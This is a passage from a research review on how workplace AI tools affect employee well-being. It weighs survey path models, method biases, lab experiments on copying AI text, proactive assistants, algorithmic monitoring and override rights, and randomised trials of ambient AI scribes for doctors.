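The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) summarises the AIM-WORK survey of more than 70,000 workers in all 27 member states. The survey found that 30% used AI tools such as chatbots. Workers reported largely positive experiences with digital technology, but the survey also found that technology for monitoring and managing people can increase stress. Averaging results across everything that counts as AI would hide that difference.

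Khan, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, analysed a separate EU survey of 8,065 employees from spring 2024. Their measure of "AI exposure" was how often algorithmic systems carried out management activities at the respondent's workplace, so it has little to do with chatbots. Exposure had a weak negative association with well-being (a standardised coefficient of −0.073). Well-being had a positive association almost three times as strong (0.209) with whether the employer provided the tools or training needed for recent digital technology, including AI.

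Employers decide whether to provide training, so this result is more useful than most. But the survey item combines tools with training, so an employer could not tell which to pay for. The well-being measure also includes whether people can pay their bills and two ratings of life as a whole. If companies that pay well also tend to train their staff, part of the association would come from wages. The link with training was weaker among people who called themselves working class than among the middle class (0.072 against 0.130), although this difference did not hold in every version of the analysis.

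Giuntella, König and Stella (2025) followed workers in Germany over time, which few studies of AI have done. According to Khan and colleagues, the study found no sizeable negative effect of occupational AI exposure on well-being or mental health, although people who themselves used AI tools reported somewhat lower life and job satisfaction. *Letter to the editor (March 22, 2026)*, which is about research on remote workers, adds that the German data suggested improvements in self-reported health and satisfaction with health.

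Occupational exposure is a score for a job title, based on how much AI could affect that kind of work. All translators get the same score, whether or not their agency has bought any AI. One advantage over asking people is that a translator's score doesn't change when she is having a bad month. But the score also doesn't distinguish a translator who is allowed to discard the AI's draft from one who has to correct it for half the usual fee. The two German results differ but are compatible, because one concerns people in exposed occupations and the other concerns people who use the tools.

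### Path models

Most employee surveys try to explain how AI affects well-being. *Employee well-being in robot, artificial intelligence and service automation-integrated workplace* (Saraswati, Fajrianthi and Sami'an, 2025) reviewed 35 quantitative studies of well-being in workplaces with AI, robots or automation, with samples of 120 to 21,689 employees. All 35 relied mainly on self-report questionnaires. Many such studies use a path model, in which researchers propose links from AI use to an intermediate step, called a mediator, and from the mediator to well-being. They then estimate the strength of each link.

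Liu, Li and Li (2026), in *The impact of generative AI use on employees' psychological distress*, surveyed 424 employees of 20 organisations in Kunming, China. Their model has two mediators, job insecurity and loneliness at work. To calculate how much distress goes with AI use through each of them, they multiplied the two arrows along the route:

indirect effect = (AI use → mediator) × (mediator → distress)

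- Through loneliness: 0.341 × 0.255 = 0.087
- Through job insecurity: 0.296 × 0.069 = 0.020

An employee who scores one point higher on AI use would therefore score about 0.11 points higher on the four-point distress scale. Four-fifths of that difference would come through loneliness.

In *How and When Organizational Artificial Intelligence Adoption Impacts Employees' Well-Being*, Pan (2025) also used job insecurity as the mediator, but asked about the company's adoption of AI instead of the employee's own use. The table compares these two studies with the surveys by Zhang and colleagues and by Chu and Chu.

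| Study | Sample | Timing | Items on AI | Outcome | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Li and Li | 424 employees in Kunming | One survey | Four, on using generative AI for work | Distress: 8 of the 12 items of the General Health Questionnaire | AI use → insecurity 0.284, loneliness 0.322; insecurity → distress 0.122; loneliness → distress 0.461 (standardised) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 360 employees in knowledge-intensive industries in China | Three surveys, two weeks apart | Three, on how often people interact with AI | Six items on satisfaction and interest in the work | AI use → meaningfulness 0.205, engagement 0.324; meaningfulness → well-being 0.347; engagement → well-being 0.156 |
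| Chu and Chu | 482 managers in Chinese manufacturing | Three surveys, three months apart | Three, on surveillance by AI | Flourishing Scale, 8 items on purpose and positive functioning | Surveillance → autonomy −0.373, distress 0.257; autonomy → well-being 0.290; distress → well-being −0.531 (standardised) |
| Pan | 262 employees of four manufacturers in Wuhan | Two surveys, one month apart | Three, on the company's adoption of AI | Six items on satisfaction and growth | Adoption → insecurity 0.19 for people anxious about using AI, −0.10 for people who are not |

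AI use appears to harm people in Kunming and benefit the employees whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed partly because the studies differ in their samples and their choice of mediators. Zhang and colleagues recruited only people who regularly worked with AI, most of them for three to five hours a day. Researchers who test only insecurity and loneliness as mediators are unlikely to find a benefit, just as those who test only meaning and engagement are unlikely to find harm.

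In the Kunming survey, the simple correlation between AI use and distress was 0.087. The model's estimated indirect effects through loneliness and insecurity add up to about 0.18 in standardised terms, twice as much. The difference may arise because AI use also made people feel better in ways that the model omits, such as by saving time, or because the model does not describe the data well. One of its fit statistics was clearly worse than the researchers' own threshold.

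The difference is larger in Pan's survey. AI adoption had almost no correlation with job insecurity (0.04), so the effect through insecurity depends on splitting employees by their anxiety about using AI. Among anxious employees, each extra point of adoption lowered satisfaction by 0.05 points on a six-point scale through job insecurity. Yet employees who reported more adoption were more satisfied overall, with a correlation of 0.28. A company that read only about the effect through insecurity might delay a system that its staff seemed to like overall.

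Job insecurity plays a similarly modest role in the Finnish data. People who used AI at work were more likely than people in workplaces without it to think that technology might soon replace them (15.5% against 5.4%), but AI users who saw no such threat reported the highest well-being of any group. About 8% of all employees saw a threat in both 2018 and 2023.

Sathish and Indradevi (2026), in *Competing strain and resource pathways linking AI-enabled work systems to employee wellbeing*, surveyed 516 employees in the Indian IT industry. AI adoption was related to technostress (stress from technology), but technostress had no significant relationship with well-being. Resilience was also related to AI adoption, and it did predict well-being.

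Chu and Chu come closest to measuring a design choice, because an employer decides whether AI tracks people's work. Managers who reported more surveillance had less autonomy three months later, as well as more distress. In another four items, managers reported how well they understood the AI systems around them, such as how those systems make decisions that affect their jobs. Managers who reported a better understanding had a little more autonomy and less distress, but the coefficients (0.093 and −0.117) were less than half the size of those for surveillance. If these associations were causal, an employer would gain more by tracking less than by explaining the tracking better.

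### Why the coefficients rarely identify a design decision

"AI use" covers too many working arrangements. People with the same AI-use score may work under quite different rules, like the two call-centre agents, only one of whom could pause the calls. If half of all users gained 0.3 standard deviations of well-being from their arrangements and the other half lost 0.2, the average effect would be a gain of 0.05. A survey would probably miss an effect that small, and an employer might conclude that AI makes no difference to staff.

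Zhang and colleagues tried to capture differences in how people work with AI by measuring "human–AI collaboration quality" with items such as "AI participates in my decision-making process". AI use was associated with more meaning and engagement only when this score was average or high. But the items measure how much the AI takes part, not how well it does so or whether the employee can overrule it. An employer who acted on this result by giving AI a part in more decisions could leave employees feeling that they no longer make decisions themselves.

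People and companies also choose whether to use AI, so those that use it may differ in other ways from those that don't, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they measured. Liu, Li and Li did not adjust for any, not even age or occupation, to keep their model simple. Their sample ranged from general staff to senior managers in software, manufacturing and government, so part of the link between AI use and insecurity may reflect differences between jobs. Pan surveyed employees at only four companies and asked them to rate whether "my company" had adopted AI. Differences between the ratings of colleagues at the same company must therefore come largely from what they had noticed or how they felt about it.

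Causation may also run the other way. An exhausted teacher might use AI more because she is too tired to write her own worksheets, and a survey would then find that AI users are exhausted. The order of the questions can also make the direction of causation harder to determine. Chu and Chu report that surveillance was associated with more distress among resilient managers than among others, and conclude that resilience can backfire. But they measured resilience three months after distress, and some managers may have rated themselves as less resilient because they had spent those months under stress.

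The mediator creates a further difficulty, which would remain even if a researcher randomly assigned who uses AI. Random assignment would make the estimated effect of AI use on loneliness trustworthy, but not the estimated effect of loneliness on distress, because loneliness was not randomly assigned. For example, a supervisor who leaves someone out of meetings could make her both lonely and distressed. In the model, the whole connection between loneliness and distress would count as an effect of loneliness and be multiplied by the effect of AI use on loneliness. An employer who then organised team lunches to offset the chatbot might see no improvement, because the lunches would not change the supervisor's behaviour.

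### How a habit of answering can look like an effect

When the same person answers all the questions in the same format, the answers can correlate even if the things they measure do not. Some people tend to agree with whatever a statement says, and others avoid the ends of the scale. Researchers call the result common method variance. Its size is easy to work out. If a habit accounts for a share h₁ of the variance of one scale and h₂ of another, and the scales have nothing else in common, then:

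correlation = √h₁ × √h₂

With 20% in each, the correlation is √0.20 × √0.20 = 0.20. That is larger in size than Pan's correlations between job insecurity and well-being (−0.12 and −0.11), and it would make up most of the 0.29 correlation between AI use and loneliness in Kunming.

The Kunming data contain signs of such a habit. Employees who reported more AI use also reported more insecurity (a correlation of 0.279), more loneliness (0.292), more worry about the ethics of AI (0.124) and better skills in handling information (0.404). People who agreed with the statements about AI tended to agree with everything else, good or bad. Employees with better information skills even felt less secure (0.304), although the researchers regard these skills as a protection against insecurity. All of these scales used the same five points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The distress scale used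 four points from "never" to "always", and it had the weakest correlation with AI use.

Another possible explanation is that people who understand AI well may have good reasons to worry about their jobs. A tendency to agree of this size is also too small to produce the 0.493 correlation between loneliness and distress, which were measured in different formats. Still, the tendency would make AI use look harmful in a survey whose statements are about loneliness and beneficial in one whose statements are about meaningful work, which could account for part of the disagreement between the Kunming survey and the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

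Researchers often respond to this concern with Harman's single-factor test, which puts all the items into one factor analysis and measures how much of the variance the first factor accounts for. Liu, Li and Li found 30.5% and accepted it because it was below 50%. Zhang and colleagues found 36.1% and used a limit of 40%. An answering habit that accounted for 20% of the variance could easily pass either limit, so the test cannot rule out a bias as large as many of the effects in these studies. Zhang and colleagues call the test a rough diagnostic. They also ran a stricter test that allows for a shared method factor, and found little sign of one.

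The national surveys are less vulnerable to a habit of agreeing. The US questionnaire asked for "yes" or "no" on concrete tasks and for a number from 0 to 10 on life satisfaction, so the habit is less likely to affect both answers.

### What repeated surveys can repair

Three of the four path models used surveys on different dates. A gap of two weeks or three months reduces the effect of passing moods, which will probably have changed by the next survey, but not of lasting habits such as a tendency to agree with survey statements. In Pan's study, the gap does not help with the half of the model that links AI adoption to job insecurity, because employees answered the questions about both in the same survey.

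A gap between surveys also does not establish which came first, unless researchers measure well-being at the start. For example, distressed managers might notice surveillance more, so that distress and reported surveillance correlate at 0.40 in the first survey. If distress in one survey correlates at 0.70 with distress in the next, surveillance in the first survey would correlate with distress in the second at 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28, even if surveillance had no effect on anyone. Chu and Chu found a correlation of 0.31. Surveillance may still be harmful, but their design could produce nearly the same figure if it were not. Had they also measured distress in the first survey, they could have tested whether surveillance predicted an increase in distress.

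A panel survey measures the same things in the same people each time. A cheerful accountant might rate her life at 8 both before and after she starts using AI, while a gloomier colleague who never uses it rates his at 6 both times. A single survey at the end would find a two-point gap in favour of AI, but a panel would show that neither of them had changed. Comparing people with themselves removes the influence of everything about them that stays the same, including temperament and lasting habits in how they answer surveys.

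Bather and colleagues cite two analyses of US adults by Perlis and colleagues. In one, people who used AI more reported more symptoms of poor mental health. The other arranged survey data to imitate a trial, to test whether depression followed AI use, and found no effect. Together, they suggest that a link can disappear once researchers take timing into account, but they provide little evidence about jobs because they covered AI use in private life as well as at work.

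Panel data can still mislead when something else changes at the same time as AI use. If the accountant received the AI tool along with a promotion, researchers would mistake the effect of the pay rise for an effect of the tool. And if they ask only whether people use AI, they can find that satisfaction fell after people started using it, but not whether the cause was a rule against rejecting the AI's output, a log that managers read, or a higher target. Adding a question about each of these to every round would cost very little. Researchers could then study people who had used AI all along and whose employer changed only one of the three.

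### Which tasks AI takes over

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked at individual tasks rather than workers' overall well-being. They asked 202 US workers to rate tasks they knew well, 171 in all, on 33 items, including whether people are free to decide how to do the task, how satisfied it makes them and whether it helps them build relationships. They then compared the ratings with an index that uses patents to estimate which tasks AI could do or greatly speed up. They counted tasks in the top quarter of the index as exposed to AI.

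Tasks exposed to AI, such as an art director's first page layouts, scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom. Less exposed tasks, such as counselling students, scored higher on emotional awareness, contact in person, building relationships and social connection. These results suggest that AI could take tasks that people enjoy and control, although the usual hope is that it will take the drudgery and leave people the interesting work.

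The main analysis also uses ratings from the language model GPT-4o. To cover more occupations, Ranjit and colleagues had it play the part of a worker and rate 10,131 tasks. On average, its ratings differed from the human workers' by 1.10 points on a five-point scale, about as much as the workers differed from each other. Random errors of that size would largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a systematic error would not. For example, if the model's ratings reflected the common belief that creative work is fun, they would be too high for all such tasks.

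The researchers tested for this in two ways. First, they added the model as an extra rater, which improved the agreement among raters by 0.108. When they shuffled the model's ratings so that they no longer matched the tasks, agreement still improved by 0.079, so about a quarter of the improvement came from the model rating particular tasks as people do. Second, and more reassuringly, they analysed the human ratings alone and confirmed six of the seven differences between exposed and less exposed tasks, all except creativity. The findings on freedom and happiness therefore have better support than the one on creativity. The differences may be small, though, because the researchers counted any difference of at least 0.1 points.

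The exposure index also doesn't show how employers will use AI, because it estimates only what AI could do. The ratings are useful because employers could collect them before deciding how to use it. In the invented example below, a designer works 40 hours a week and rates how happy each task makes her from 1 to 5. AI saves her five hours under each of two plans, but her employer fills those hours differently.

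| Task | Happiness rating | Hours now | AI does some layouts; she gets more formatting | AI does some formatting; she gets more layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing layouts | 4.5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Formatting files | 2 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Meeting clients | 4 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Average per hour** | | **3.4** | **3.1** | **3.7** |

The designer would report the same number of hours saved by AI under both plans. Her task ratings distinguish the plans, and they also show which task to give back to her if the employer has chosen badly. The calculation assumes that her ratings stay the same, which is doubtful. She may enjoy layouts less if she spends the time correcting the AI's drafts, and she may enjoy each hour less if she does 15 hours of them instead of 10. Dull tasks can also be worth keeping. The worker interviewed by Högemann and colleagues lost the small jobs that had given him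 a mental break.

How the AI behaves during a task may matter as much as which task it does. Ranjit and colleagues also asked 197 people in technical jobs, mostly in software, data or IT, which traits they would give an AI system for the same tasks. These developers preferred it to be polite, while the workers wanted it to be straightforward, and the gap averaged 1.6 points in the 16 sectors where it was significant. The developers did not necessarily build tools for the workers in the survey, and the sector figures again rely on GPT-4o's ratings.

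The researchers propose several features that would leave more of the enjoyable work to people. A writing tool could ask workers for their two or three main ideas before it starts drafting. A design tool could let them switch AI off for brainstorming and on for formatting, or mark steps they want to do themselves. These proposals are specific enough for a developer to build, but the survey cannot show whether they would make anyone happier, because none of the respondents had used them.

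## Experiments that change how people use AI for a task

An experiment can test proposals like these because the researcher decides who works in which way. If the researcher randomly assigns people either to paste in a chatbot's answers or to use the chatbot to develop their own ideas, both groups should include similar numbers of people who were already tired or bored with their jobs. If the groups then feel different afterwards, and the difference is too large to be chance, it comes from the way of working.

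A difference in results between groups comes from everything that differed in how they were treated, which may be more than the researcher intended. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) had students think up theme park attractions on a video call, monitored by either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed". In one experiment, the AI stayed on the call throughout and sent a written message asking for more ideas, while the assistant dropped in and gave the message aloud. Students monitored by the AI had 2.3 fewer ideas than those monitored by the assistant. When they repeated the experiment with both monitors present throughout and both messages in writing, the gap was 1.6. Part of the first gap may have come from the way the message was delivered, although two samples of this size could also differ that much by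 chance.

### Writing alone, with AI or by copying from it

Yidan Yin of Pennsylvania State University and three colleagues compared pasting AI text with collaborating with AI in a 2026 experiment published in *Scientific Reports*. Tkacik (2026) describes the experiment for the university in *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*. The researchers recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each participant did two writing tasks that resembled their daily work. For the first task, one group wrote without AI, another developed their own ideas with it, and a third copied and pasted its text. Everyone did the second task without AI.

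The table compares people who copied with people who wrote both texts themselves.

| Rating | After the first task | After the second task |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the text | Nearly 20% lower | No figure given |
| Confidence in doing the task without AI | Nearly 10% lower | Still lower |
| Meaningfulness of the work | Nearly 10% lower | Still lower |
| Satisfaction with the result | Higher (enjoyment and satisfaction rose by up to 29%) | 21% lower |

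People who had collaborated with the AI gave about the same ratings as those who wrote alone. But with about 90 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so collaboration may still have a small positive or negative effect.

Ownership fell the most of the three measures, but its decline is the least surprising, since people who paste in text that AI wrote are right to say it is less their own. The falls in confidence and meaningfulness are more informative, especially because they persisted after participants stopped copying. Yin considers these falls hard to reverse by returning to manual work, but participants had returned to it for only one task, in an experiment that took 20 to 30 minutes.

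Immediately after copying, people enjoyed the task more but found it less meaningful. An employer who surveyed staff only on satisfaction at that point would conclude that copying was good for them. The later drop in satisfaction is harder to interpret. People may have been less happy with their own text because they had just seen a more polished one, in which case the drop reflects their judgement of the text more than a change in their well-being.

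The manipulation represents a decision about whether a job lets people help write what they send. Few employers order staff to paste, but Yin points out that pressure to be as productive as possible may encourage it, because pasting saves time. The experiment shows how people feel after copying, but not whether a target of, say, 40 replies an hour makes them copy. A researcher would have to vary the target to test that.

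*Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) also found, in a study of 408 people, that those who completed a task with AI felt less meaning and ownership than those who did it manually. The effect was weaker for participants who were highly satisfied with their jobs.

### Who has the ideas

Employers could also divide a task so that people do the thinking and AI does the drafting. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the next. On the second day they assigned each student at random to one of three ways of working:

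- ChatGPT supplied the idea, outline, draft and edits, and the student approved or rejected them.
- The student supplied the idea and outline, and ChatGPT drafted and edited.
- The two worked together at every stage.

The students who could only approve were less satisfied with the process than the other two groups. On a seven-point scale, their average rating of its flexibility fell from 5.10 on the first day to 4.31 on the second. Their stories were also worse, and the change in raters' scores for overall quality was 0.43 points lower than for students who worked with ChatGPT throughout. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took. A company that publishes this kind of writing would therefore have little reason to leave people out of the early stages.

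The evidence on well-being is weaker than that on quality. Hosanagar and Ahn also compared how much each group's ratings had changed since the first day, to account for differences that existed before anyone used AI. Flexibility ratings fell further in the approve-only group, but not by enough to rule out chance. ChatGPT 3.5 is also an old model by now, and students might mind their small role less if a better model wrote stories they were proud of. Hosanagar and Ahn expect otherwise, because they think people will still want control as AI improves.

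*When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) tested whether simply knowing that AI did the creative part of a task matters. Representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people rated slogans for a campaign about drinking more water. The same slogans were attributed to either an AI system or a human professional. The AI label lowered the task's meaning by only 0.07 standard deviations. It also reduced the share of people who offered a slogan of their own by 3.4 percentage points, from a base of roughly a quarter, mainly because of the Dutch sample. If a label has so small an effect, most of the loss of meaning among people who copy AI output probably comes from having little to do. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different tasks and questions.

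### Going back to work without AI

Most jobs mix tasks that AI can help with and tasks that it can't, so employers also decide which tasks workers do with AI and in what order. *Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*, by Yukun Liu and four colleagues (American Association for Physician Leadership), describes four experiments from 2025 with over 3,500 people. Some participants used AI for a first task, such as an email or a performance review, and then did a different task alone. Others did both tasks without help (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

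The AI improved people's work on the first task. Performance reviews, for example, were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when people then did a task without AI, their intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake) fell by an average of 11%, and their boredom rose by 20%. Both measures stayed about the same for people who worked without AI throughout.

Participants also felt less in control while using AI and regained their sense of control when they worked alone. Their motivation fell when they worked alone, although under self-determination theory it would be expected to recover along with control. An employer who measured only felt autonomy would have missed this drop. The researchers suggest that AI removes the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the interesting ones. Alternatively, ordinary work may feel slow right after easy work, in which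 case the boredom might pass within the hour.

The researchers recommend alternating between AI-assisted and independent tasks, and starting the day with demanding solo work. The second suggestion fits their results better. If each return to solo work lowers motivation, alternating would lower it more often. Neither suggestion follows directly from the experiments, which compared people who had used AI with people who had not. A further experiment could give everyone the same four tasks, two of them with AI, and vary only the order.

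### An assistant that speaks without being asked

In their videos of a team meeting, Ghosh and colleagues varied whether the AI assistant, called TAI, gave good or poor advice (competence) and whether it spoke uninvited or only when called on (proactivity). Each participant watched all four versions in random order. Participants with supervisory jobs answered as the team leader, while the others answered as team members and judged the leader's position.

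The table shows the average motivating potential score from the Job Diagnostic Survey.

| Point of view and quality of advice | TAI waits | TAI speaks uninvited | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, poor advice | 46.0 | 43.9 | −2.1 |
| Leader, good advice | 50.2 | 21.5 | −28.7 |
| Team members, poor advice | 48.3 | 41.1 | −7.2 |
| Team members, good advice | 40.8 | 18.1 | −22.7 |

Good advice lowered the leader's score only when TAI offered it uninvited. When TAI waited to be asked, leaders gave the competent version the higher score. Participants' direct ratings of how meaningful the job was show a similar pattern. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that work generally felt better with a less competent AI, but this describes an average that combines the two opposite effects. Across both kinds of behaviour, the leader's score was 45 with poor advice and 36 with good advice. A developer should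 therefore change when the assistant speaks rather than make its advice worse.

Team members, however, scored the leader's job lower with good advice than with poor advice, even when TAI waited. One remarked that the leader seemed to have few ideas and needed to consult TAI, whereas a leader who corrected a clumsy assistant looked capable. With 25 people in each group, the smaller gaps in the table could be chance. Still, the results suggest asking colleagues as well as users, since a leader may welcome help that lowers her standing among colleagues.

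In the videos, being proactive also meant interrupting. The competent, proactive TAI finished the leader's sentences, which few people would like from a human colleague either. An assistant that silently put the same suggestion on her screen would also be proactive, and might do her much less harm. Participants also had trouble picturing themselves in the meeting in which TAI gave poor advice uninvited. On average, they rated how well they could do so at 3.84 out of 7, just below the midpoint, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the ratings for all four meetings as above it.

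### Monitoring and the right to overrule

In their largest experiment, Schlund and Zitek asked 814 US adults to imagine selling products by telephone. The employer would use either an algorithm or a person to analyse a sample of their calls, either to evaluate their performance or to give them feedback for their development. Participants then rated their autonomy from 1 to 7.

| Purpose of the analysis | Algorithm | Person | Difference |
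|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 2.49 | 2.85 | −0.36 |
| Development | 3.18 | 3.03 | +0.15 |

Schlund and Zitek found that people felt less autonomous under algorithms than under human monitors when the monitoring was for evaluation, but found no reliable difference when it was for development. Changing the purpose from evaluation to development raised autonomy by 0.69 points under the algorithm and by 0.18 under a person. An employer could therefore keep the software and stop using it for appraisals, which may be easier than hiring people to listen to calls. However, participants were only told the purpose, whereas a real sales agent would find out whether the "feedback" came up at her next pay review.

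Keeping people involved may not be enough to make monitoring acceptable. In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova (2026) asked 2,172 Dutch adults to judge a workplace that introduced a safety system run by human supervisors, by AI alone or by both. They expected work to be less satisfying and less meaningful under AI or the combination than under human supervisors alone. Results differed when people actually worked for an AI manager. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 people played an online game as workers under human or AI managers. AI management did not reduce their motivation, even where pay was lower.

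One experiment varied when people gained the right to overrule an AI. HR Dive reports that 161 participants did online tasks simulating work in which AI makes managerial decisions. Those who could overrule the AI early became more motivated, while a delay appeared to reduce motivation. Employers could realistically face this choice. A bank, for example, might make new staff follow its system for six months before trusting them to depart from it. The University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (2024) adds that early autonomy worked best when combined with incentive pay. This calls for caution in drawing conclusions about well-being, because people who work harder for a bonus are not necessarily happier.

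### What a rating after one task can stand for

The design decisions are much clearer in these experiments than in most surveys, but the outcome measures are less satisfactory. A scale suited to a single task should give different scores when the task changes and stable scores when it doesn't, and people should understand its questions as being about the last few minutes. Cronbach's alpha can't show whether a scale meets either requirement.

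| Source | Design decision | Outcome measure | Evidence for use after one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkacik | Whether people compose or paste | Ownership, confidence, meaningfulness | Scales not named |
| Hosanagar and Ahn | Who supplies the idea and outline | Single questions on satisfaction and flexibility | Refer to the writing process just used; no alpha possible |
| American Association for Physician Leadership | Which tasks come with AI, and in what order | Intrinsic motivation, boredom, sense of control | Scales not named |
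| Ghosh and colleagues | Whether the assistant speaks uninvited | Altered job and ownership questionnaires; one question on meaningfulness | Alphas of 0.73 or more, but both questionnaires are about people's own jobs |
| Schlund and Zitek | Who monitors, and for what purpose | Four adapted items on feeling controlled | Alphas of 0.75 to 0.89; items refer to the monitoring itself |
| HR Dive | When people may overrule the AI | Motivation | Scale not named |

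Even a perfect momentary scale would measure something narrower than well-being. Nikolova and colleagues distinguish the meaning of a task from the meaning of someone's work as a whole. A press officer who pastes in a press release may find that release pointless and still think her career worthwhile. Similarly, ten minutes of boredom is not burnout, and though repeated boredom might contribute to burnout over a year, a half-hour experiment cannot detect that.

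Effects may also fade. Nikolova and colleagues cite an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which access to ChatGPT raised job satisfaction, but the gain had disappeared after two weeks. The losses in the other experiments might disappear as fast, or they might grow as people forget how to do the work themselves.

Online participants are also unusual workers. *What's in a Queue?* (2026) tests design choices much like those in the call-centre example, such as whether people choose the order of their jobs and whether they can see the queue. It recruited only Prolific workers aged 18 to 40 with an approval rating of at least 99%. People who have learned to satisfy almost every client may tolerate a rigid queue more readily than employees would. Researchers also cannot easily see what else participants have open on their screens. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, found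 that people used outside tools, including chatbots, more often when they knew AI would judge their work. If some people in a "no AI" group secretly use AI, the experiment will understate its effect.

The lack of an employer is easier to fix. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) gave 449 people a paid job with the chance of a second contract, and varied whether evaluators could see how much each worker relied on AI. When asked later whether their feedback should include this information, about 30% of workers wanted it removed, which suggests they took the consequences seriously. A similar experiment could measure strain while a contract is at stake.

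### Testing override rights and monitoring together

None of these experiments varies both workers' right to overrule the AI and whether they are monitored, although software that lets workers overrule the AI can easily monitor them too. Suppose a company uses AI to propose replies to customers. It randomly assigns support agents to four versions of the job, and a month later the agents rate their autonomy from 1 to 5. The averages here are invented.

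| | Managers cannot see agents' screens | Managers can see agents' screens |
|---|---|---|
| Agents must send the AI's reply | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Agents may change the reply | 3.8 | 2.8 |

Two separate studies could each miss the most important number. A study of override rights without monitoring would find a gain of 1.0. A study of monitoring among agents who must send the reply would find a loss of 0.2. Adding the two effects to the starting point gives a prediction for agents who have the right and are watched:

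2.8 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 3.6

Their actual average is 2.8. The difference of −0.8 is the interaction, or how much the effect of one decision depends on the other. Here, being watched removes most of the benefit of the right to overrule, perhaps because agents fear having to justify each change. The company could check that explanation by counting how often agents in each group change a reply.

The interaction also affects what the company should do. If it already watched screens and tested only the right to overrule, it would see a gain of 0.2 and might withdraw the right as useless. The full experiment shows that it should keep the right and stop watching screens. Reporting the right's average benefit, 0.6, would mislead in the same way as reporting the average effect of TAI's competence, because each agent's screen is either watched or not.

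Detecting an interaction takes a large sample because it is calculated from four averages, each with its own sampling error. If agents' ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the company would need about 200 agents for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.8 points, and about 800 for one of 0.4 points. Schlund and Zitek's 814 participants were about enough for the interaction they found, which was 0.43 standard deviations. A real call centre would need even more agents, because the company would have to assign whole teams to each version. Otherwise, agents who sit together would notice that only some of them are allowed to change replies.

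## Trials and observation of AI tools in real workplaces

In a workplace trial, people use AI for weeks or months in jobs they already have, so researchers can measure outcomes, such as burnout, that a half-hour experiment cannot detect. The best evidence so far comes from doctors. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system can learn from a trial whether doctors feel better with it than without it. But if the trial only compares doctors who have the system with doctors who don't, it cannot help the hospital choose features and rules after buying it, such as whether doctors must see more patients in the time they save.

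### Randomised trials of AI scribes

An ambient AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the note for the medical record, which the doctor checks. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at UCLA with 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties. For two months, from November 2024 to January 2025, a third had Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third had Nabla, a rival product, and a third wrote notes as usual. The main outcome was the time they spent on notes. They also answered questionnaires on exhaustion and the mental load of their tasks, as well as the Mini-Z, which covers burnout, stress and the work environment.

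*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial at the University of Wisconsin's health system. All 66 practitioners, 48 of them physicians, eventually received an AI scribe called Abridge. They were randomly assigned to start in one of three waves, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. This design lets researchers compare people who have the tool with people still waiting for it, and each person's scores with their own earlier ones. The second comparison was useful because the last wave began the trial more burnt out than the other two (2.74 on a five-point scale, against 2.36 and 2.33).

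In a third trial, 160 outpatient clinicians used two products, A and B, in random order (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing ambient scribes*).

| Trial and measure | Comparison | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA: work exhaustion, 0–4 | DAX or usual notes | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) |
| | Nabla or usual notes | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| UCLA: task load, 0–400 | DAX or usual notes | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) |
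| | Nabla or usual notes | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| UCLA: Mini-Z, 10–50, higher is better | DAX or usual notes | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) |
| | Nabla or usual notes | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
| Wisconsin: exhaustion and disengagement, 1–5 | Abridge or usual notes | −0.44 (−0.62 to −0.25) |
| Wisconsin: professional fulfilment, 1–5 | Abridge or usual notes | +0.14 (+0.004 to +0.28) |
| Chowdhury and colleagues: satisfaction with workflow, 1–7 | Product B or product A | +0.60 (+0.32 to +0.90) |

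Exhaustion fell substantially in the Wisconsin trial, by roughly 0.6 standard deviations of the scores before the trial. The share of practitioners with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Fulfilment rose much less. The interval for that rise just excludes zero, but it did not meet the stricter significance threshold the researchers had set because they had two main outcomes. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* also describes the rise as too small to be meaningful. The tool seems to have made the job less draining without making it much more rewarding, a difference that a single well-being score could have hidden.

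Both products in the UCLA trial probably helped. Two of Nabla's intervals just include zero, but its estimates are very close to the other product's. The researchers describe the benefits as potential and want larger trials to confirm them.

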